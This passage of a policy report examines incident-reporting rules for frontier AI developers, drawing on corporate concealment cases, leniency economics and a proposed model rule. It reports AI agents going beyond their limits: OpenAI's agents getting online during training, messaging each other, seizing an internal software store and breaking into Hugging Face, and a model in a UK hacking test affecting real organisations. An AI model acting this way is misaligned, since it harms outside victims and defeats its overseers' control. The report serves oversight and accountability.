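| What triggers a report | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Close to California's definition | Death, serious harm, infrastructure disruption; also serious cybersecurity breaches under the code |
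| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | A yearly anonymised summary | A yearly report from the new office | No individual reports; confidentiality rules apply |
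| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

### Changes in California since August 2026

In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be strengthened. Its request included a definition that would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because it described conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The legislative session ended ten days later without a change to the reporting rule.

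On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. They set criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems and require the state to open a registry of auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans*, 2026). The agencies' recommendations, announced on 18 November, include widening incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

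None of this was law by early December. Four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and a new legislature would take office on 7 December (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he wants "full incident reporting" in the law. If he calls a special session, the new rules could take effect as soon as they pass.

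### The White House and the threat of a federal override

At the end of September 2026, executives from the leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The endorsement is not binding, so a company that later concealed an incident would face any penalties that state or European law imposed, but none for breaking its commitment to the White House.

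Federal law could still weaken the state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In August 2026 The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked and the administration as still trying to stop states from acting alone. OpenAI wants a national law with mandatory safety standards, and its head of global affairs thinks one could come in early 2027.

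A federal law could override SB 53, either replacing California's reporting rule with a stronger one or removing it without a replacement. SB 53 also lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of California's, if the federal rule is at least as strict.

### How many reports companies have filed

California has not made public how many incident reports it has received. From January 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary, and the attorney general must publish a similar one on employees' reports. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

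No penalty under California's SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. The state's attorney general, the only official who can seek one, sued OpenAI in November under other state laws. New York's law had not yet taken effect, and the European Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months.

Even a count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious had happened, that developers had judged every incident to be below the threshold, or that they had ignored the law. The summary will also combine the reports and remove the companies' names, so outsiders could not use it to check whether OpenAI or any other developer reports faster after a scandal than before.

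## Designing incident reporting for AI developers

California's lawmakers are drafting stronger reporting rules for AI developers, and officials in New York and Brussels are still working out how to apply theirs. The company histories and the studies are relevant to most of the choices they face, including which events to cover and how to treat a company that has already concealed something.

### Which events to report

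Failures are easiest to hide when they have not hurt anyone yet, so a rule that requires reports only after an injury lets companies choose whether to disclose them. A rule could instead require a report whenever an AI model does certain things, such as entering a computer system without permission.

Published proposals for AI incident reporting are incomplete. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, proposes that governments require disclosure of severe incidents and set up a voluntary, anonymous database for other incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, favours a system for tracking harm that AI causes after release. Neither proposal would clearly have required OpenAI to report in May 2026 that its agents had got online during training.

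Incident reporting rules need to cover testing, including tests run by outside organisations. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a hacking test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's limits and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and that Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. A rule that covered only released products, or only a developer's own tests, would have missed this incident.

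The available figures suggest that a broad trigger would not overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models' activity. The search found four incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others as serious. OpenAI had more than 80 losses of control during testing, according to California's attorney general, but an office could read that many reports. A greater concern is that developers might run fewer realistic tests, since each one could produce something to report. Keeping the first notice short and free of penalties would reduce that risk.

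### Who decides that an event counts

The reporting deadlines for GM and Facebook started when the companies decided that a fault was reportable, and both were slow to decide. The US rule for consumer products leaves less room for delay. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a dangerous defect. If it is unsure, it may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 business days. It must report even if it has not found the cause, whereas GM spent years looking for one. Henry, O'Donnell and Gopal (2026), in *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting*, add that a company is also responsible for what it would have learned through reasonable diligence. They sum up the commission's advice as "When in doubt, report."

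Even a well-worded reporting rule needs enforcement. The bicycle parts maker Shimano received thousands of warranty claims between 2013 and 2022 about cranksets that came apart during rides. It changed the design or manufacture nine times without telling the commission, and reported the problem only when it recalled 680,000 cranksets in 2023. In March 2026 it agreed to pay $11.5 million, or about $17 per crankset. NHTSA fined GM about $16 per car over its ignition switch.

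The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident reports among the choices California still has to make. The developer could report what happened and how serious it thinks the event was, and the state could decide what to do next. Developers can reasonably object that their engineers understand an odd event better than a state official does, and that early reports will often be wrong. But an official can receive the facts without understanding the event, and many reports to the CPSC lead to no action.

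The developer would still have to judge borderline events, so it should record those it decides not to report and let an outside reviewer check a random sample. Suppose it rejects 200 events in a year, 20 of them wrongly. A reviewer who checks 20 of the 200 has a 10 per cent chance of seeing any particular event, but about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong decision. Such checks would therefore probably detect frequent underreporting, though they would usually miss an isolated case.

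### What outside reviewers can find

In the company histories, concealed problems often came out when someone compared a company's reports with its internal records. For AI, the main records are logs of what the models did, so developers have to keep them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three of its four incidents after searching about 141,000 logs. The search had missed some logs, including those containing the fourth incident, which had happened in January. Staff noticed the missing logs in August because they were collecting material to share with METR, an outside organization.

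METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how much a public report can leave out. METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was based on the internal version of a later report. The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

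In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, but its readers could not have known how close that estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

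According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on that work and held about 15 interviews. This is roughly half a year of one person's time. Access at other companies is possible too, since Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

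METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster, so the public saw little of it. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) objects to relying on outsiders' private judgment, because nobody can develop safety standards from evidence they cannot see. Her objection is strong for research data. A description of how a model got past its monitoring would usually help competitors less than research data would, so incident reports should need fewer redactions. METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it negotiated the right to say when redactions affected its findings. A law could give every reviewer that right.

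Reviewers also need independence. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, to check safety commitments and report incidents. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that Anthropic then gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and no longer has a veto over their published risk analysis. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, has social ties to AI companies' staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The banking supervisors whom Amodei cited as a precedent get their access from the law. Lawmakers could address much of Gyges's objection by having the state choose the reviewers and barring developers from removing them.

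### Warnings from victims and employees

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, just as outsiders linked GM's ignition switch to its airbags before GM did. A reporting rule should therefore use what victims know. A victim may not know which company's agent attacked it, but the state could send the technical details to every frontier developer and require each to search its logs. Some searches would find nothing because the intruder was human, but the extra work seems manageable for companies that can already search hundreds of millions of logs.

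Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool data on AI incidents, and a regulator could compare the pooled claims with what developers had reported. NHTSA staff found death claims missing from Honda's reports by making a similar comparison.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators. SB 53 protects only some employees, and only for certain dangers. Developers might fear that wider protection would let staff leak security flaws or research secrets, so the law could protect any employee who reports an incident to the state, which can keep it confidential, but not those who publish it.

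Federal prosecutors already use whistleblowers to get companies to report crimes sooner. If an employee reports a crime to both the company and the Justice Department, the company can still earn leniency by reporting it to the department within 120 days of the employee's internal report. A company whose managers ignore the warning, as managers at Mitsubishi did, could lose that chance.

### Rewards for prompt reports

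Reporting pays only if it costs less than the risk of being caught hiding the problem, so governments often offer leniency to companies that come forward. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, revised in May 2025, promised not to prosecute a company that met four conditions:

- it reported the crime voluntarily and reasonably promptly, before prosecutors knew of it or were about to find out;
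- it cooperated fully with the investigation;
- it fixed the problem and its causes;
- there were no aggravating circumstances, such as severe harm or a recent case over similar misconduct.

The company still had to give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims. If it reported in good faith but missed one of the requirements for a voluntary report, it could usually expect a non-prosecution agreement shorter than three years, no monitor, and a fine 75 per cent below the bottom of the suggested range. The policy calls this a "near miss", but the term here does not mean an accident that almost happened.

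The US Justice Department gave no credit for voluntary disclosure to companies that already had a duty to report to it. Boeing's 2021 agreement required it to pass on evidence of fraud against regulators, so its 2024 disclosure of false factory stamps might not have qualified. This condition makes sense because rewarding companies for meeting an existing duty weakens it. Under AI rules, a prompt mandatory report should likewise not reduce a developer's fines for other conduct.

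Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) argue in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* that reducing fines for companies that report themselves can increase the harm companies do. In their model, a company chooses how much profitable misconduct to engage in and continues until someone detects the misconduct or the company reports it. Suppose each unit of misconduct earns 3 and brings a fine of 2 on detection, leaving 1. If the company gets half off the fine for reporting itself, it keeps 2, so it engages in more misconduct before coming forward.

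The table gives the total harm in their worked example, where the company has a 40 per cent chance of being caught in each period.

| Fine as a share of the profit from misconduct | Harm with no discount | Harm with 50% off for self-reporting | Harm with 90% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 7.9 | 9.2 | 11.6 |
| One-third | 14.6 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| One-sixth | 17.3 | 17.2 | 17.0 |

Discounts reduce harm slightly when fines are very low, because they end the misconduct sooner. When fines are higher, a 90 per cent discount raises harm by almost half. In every column, raising the fine reduces harm far more than any discount does. If a company can commit the misconduct only once, a discount never reduces harm, because there is no ongoing misconduct to end.

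Admati and colleagues also model discounts on fines for companies with compliance programmes that make detection more likely. With the higher fine, a voluntary programme that raised the chance of detection from 40 to 60 per cent, in return for a 40 per cent discount, increased harm by about a fifth. The same programme reduced harm by more than a quarter when it was compulsory and earned no discount. Admati and colleagues therefore prefer mandatory monitoring, whistleblower programmes and audited reporting duties (*The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs*, CLS Blue Sky Blog).

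The model assumes that the company keeps some of its profit, but under the Justice Department's policy the company must give up all of it if prosecutors can measure it. The objection applies better to a programme that federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced in February 2026, which offered to waive all financial penalties for companies that reported fraud, even if the press had already exposed it. The model also concerns deliberate misconduct, whereas an AI agent's escape from a test is usually an accident. But a developer chooses how much to spend on containing its AI systems, and it profits from moving faster. Leniency should therefore cover the accident but not a decision to run dangerous tests without adequate safeguards.

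The Justice Department says leniency brings in cases it would otherwise miss and lets it pursue the individuals responsible. In March 2026 it extended this leniency policy to almost all corporate crime. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), the "near miss" discount is now between 50 and 75 per cent, and the new policy appears to replace the Manhattan programme.

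### Repeat offenders

The new policy is also stricter with repeat offenders. The 2025 version counted a criminal case or settlement against a company only if it was less than five years old and involved similar misconduct. The 2026 version counts any case from the past five years, and older cases that involved similar misconduct. When Cruise filed its false report in 2023, GM's 2015 settlement would have been too old to count under the 2025 version. It could have counted under the 2026 version, although Cruise might have argued that the record belonged to a different company.

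Repeat offenders deserve heavier penalties, but withdrawing leniency for self-reporting can lead them to hide the next failure. Suppose a first offender pays 50 for a failure it reports and 200 for one it is caught hiding, and the chance of being caught is 0.3. Hiding costs 60 on average, so the company reports. If a repeat offender pays 100 for reporting, hiding is cheaper. Reporting would be cheaper again only if the penalty for hiding rose above about 333 or the chance of being caught rose above 0.5. Lawmakers who withdraw leniency from a company with a bad record should therefore also send in inspectors.

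### Using reports as evidence

Officials used the disclosures of Coors, Boeing and OpenAI against them, which gives other companies a reason to put less in writing. One alternative is the system that NASA has run for the FAA since 1976, which lets pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report their mistakes. NASA removes the names, and FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a mistake some other way, it waives the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, as long as the mistake was not deliberate and the person has had no violation in the past five years. Accidents and crimes are not protected.

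Trout and colleagues want a similar database for AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency. But anonymity would be harder to keep than in aviation, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. A detailed account of an escaped model would often identify the company. Developers would therefore need legal protection more than anonymity.

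Critics of such protection point out that a company could report its worst conduct and then claim immunity. Aviation's exclusions partly address this problem. Addressing the rest depends on protecting the report but not the facts in it, so that prosecutors can still use logs, witnesses and other records. But a prosecutor who has read the report knows which logs to ask for, so this protection may be worth little to a company. A rule could offer more protection for near misses, by waiving any fine for the event itself, and less once someone outside the company has been harmed. Victims should keep their right to sue in either case, since they did not agree to these terms.

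### Executives

The manager who delays a report often gains from the delay while the company bears the risk. Fines on the company do not change that, but criminal cases against individuals do. The Sullivan case established that an executive can be convicted over a company's silence about a data breach. Henry and colleagues describe a similar case in product safety, the first in which the government pursued individuals for failing to report a defect to the CPSC. The defect was in dehumidifiers made by Gree, which could catch fire, and the case led to a $91 million criminal settlement by the company and prison sentences for executives. A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison.

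Fines on executives are much weaker because companies can pay them. Admati and colleagues note that Google's parent, Alphabet, has agreed to cover its directors and executive officers as far as Delaware law allows. The law excludes deliberate crimes from this coverage, but only after a final court judgment, which is rare. An AI rule could forbid companies from reimbursing these fines.

Personal liability could also discourage managers from asking questions. To counter that, a rule could hold an executive responsible for searching for incidents as well as reporting them, so that she would gain little from not knowing about them. Every quarter, she would certify that staff had searched the logs and recorded every event they considered, and she would be liable if she signed without checking.

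### After a proven concealment

GM's monitor had no authority to judge what the company reported, and Ford reviewed its own past recalls. If an AI developer conceals an incident, an outside monitor with access to its logs should review its past decisions not to report and tell the state which ones were wrong.

The company will want to protect its trade secrets and may fear a fine for everything the monitor finds. The monitor could therefore report secrets only to the state, and the state could charge one fixed sum for all past omissions, as NHTSA did with Fiat Chrysler. The monitor should also cover the whole company, because Fiat Chrysler's and Boeing's next failures came from parts of the business that their settlements had largely not addressed. Attention to safety tends to fade, so the state could keep checking a random sample of decisions for several years after the monitor leaves.

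### A sample rule and the Hugging Face break-in

A rule built on these choices might read:

1. A frontier developer must report when an AI model, in training, testing or use, reaches a system, account or other model that it was not authorised to reach, or hides its actions from monitoring.
2. The deadline runs from when any employee or contractor knows the facts, whether or not anyone has judged them serious. The developer has 3 days to send the state a short notice and 15 days to send a full account.
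3. The developer must warn any outside organisation affected within 24 hours of identifying it.
4. An organisation that suspects an AI model has entered its systems may notify the state, which alerts all frontier developers. They have 2 days to search their logs and reply.
5. The developer must keep its logs for two years and list every event it decides not to report. A reviewer chosen by the state checks a random sample each quarter.
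6. The state may not use a punctual notice as evidence against the developer, or fine it for the event, unless the event harmed outsiders or resulted from deliberate or reckless conduct.
7. Concealment carries a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and a monitor who re-examines the previous three years of decisions. Executives certify compliance and pay their own fines.

The table applies the deadlines to the events of 2026. The state office would be California's Office of Emergency Services, which already receives reports under SB 53.

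| What OpenAI's staff learned | Notice to the state due | Full account due | Others to warn | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: agents in training had got online and exchanged messages | About 29 May | About 10 June | Owners of any outside sites the agents had used, once identified | Told a security conference on 5 August |
| 27 June: agents in a security test were behind suspicious activity | 30 June | 12 July | None known at the time | Published it on 26 August |
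| 5 July: agents had taken control of an internal software store | 8 July | 20 July | The software's maker, by 6 July | Told the maker by 6 July; published it on 26 August |
| 19 July: an alert led staff towards the Hugging Face break-in | 22 July | 3 August | Hugging Face, within a day of identifying it | Told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

OpenAI would have met the last notice deadline easily. But the state would have received two notices before the July outage, and a third would have been due on the day the break-in began. The OpenAI leaders who handled the outage did not know about the agents' message board, so having to send the notices through one office might also have helped people inside the company connect the incidents.

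Hugging Face's own warning could have helped. If it had notified the state on 13 July, the last day of the intrusion, OpenAI would have had to search its logs and reply by 15 July, five days before it actually told Hugging Face.

The rule might still not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, a day before the third notice was due, and a reporting rule gives officials no power to stop a test. Even with the power to order emergency shutdowns, which California's agencies have recommended, officials would have had to understand two short notices within days. The rule also depended on the team that saw the agents online in May recognising that this was reportable. A company that trained only its lawyers in the rule would probably miss the deadline.

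### What a regulator should publish

California's anonymised yearly summary will not show whether a particular developer is becoming more honest. A count for each company would not show this either, because counts also rise with use, as Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. California partly solved this problem for driverless cars by making companies report both collisions and miles driven. If an AI developer's reports rise from 40 to 60 while its agents' working hours triple, its rate of reported incidents has halved.

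For each developer, a regulator should publish:

- the date of each incident, the date any employee first knew of it and the date of the report;
- who found it first, whether the developer, a victim, a reviewer or a journalist;
- how many hours its agents worked in training, testing and use, and what share of the logs it searched;
- how many rejected events the reviewer checked, and how many the developer should have reported;
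- what share of the incidents known from victims, insurers and court cases appeared in its reports;
- any correction, with the date the developer first had the missing information.

The regulator could hold back technical details until the developer had fixed the flaw, but it should publish the dates at once. If a developer files more reports over time, the reviewer's sample contains few wrong decisions and outsiders find few incidents first, the developer is probably looking harder and hiding less. If its reports fall while victims and journalists find more of its incidents, it is probably hiding more or has stopped looking. The share of logs it searched would help the regulator tell which. With only a few incidents a year, one unlucky case could change any of these shares, so the regulator should publish several years of figures together.
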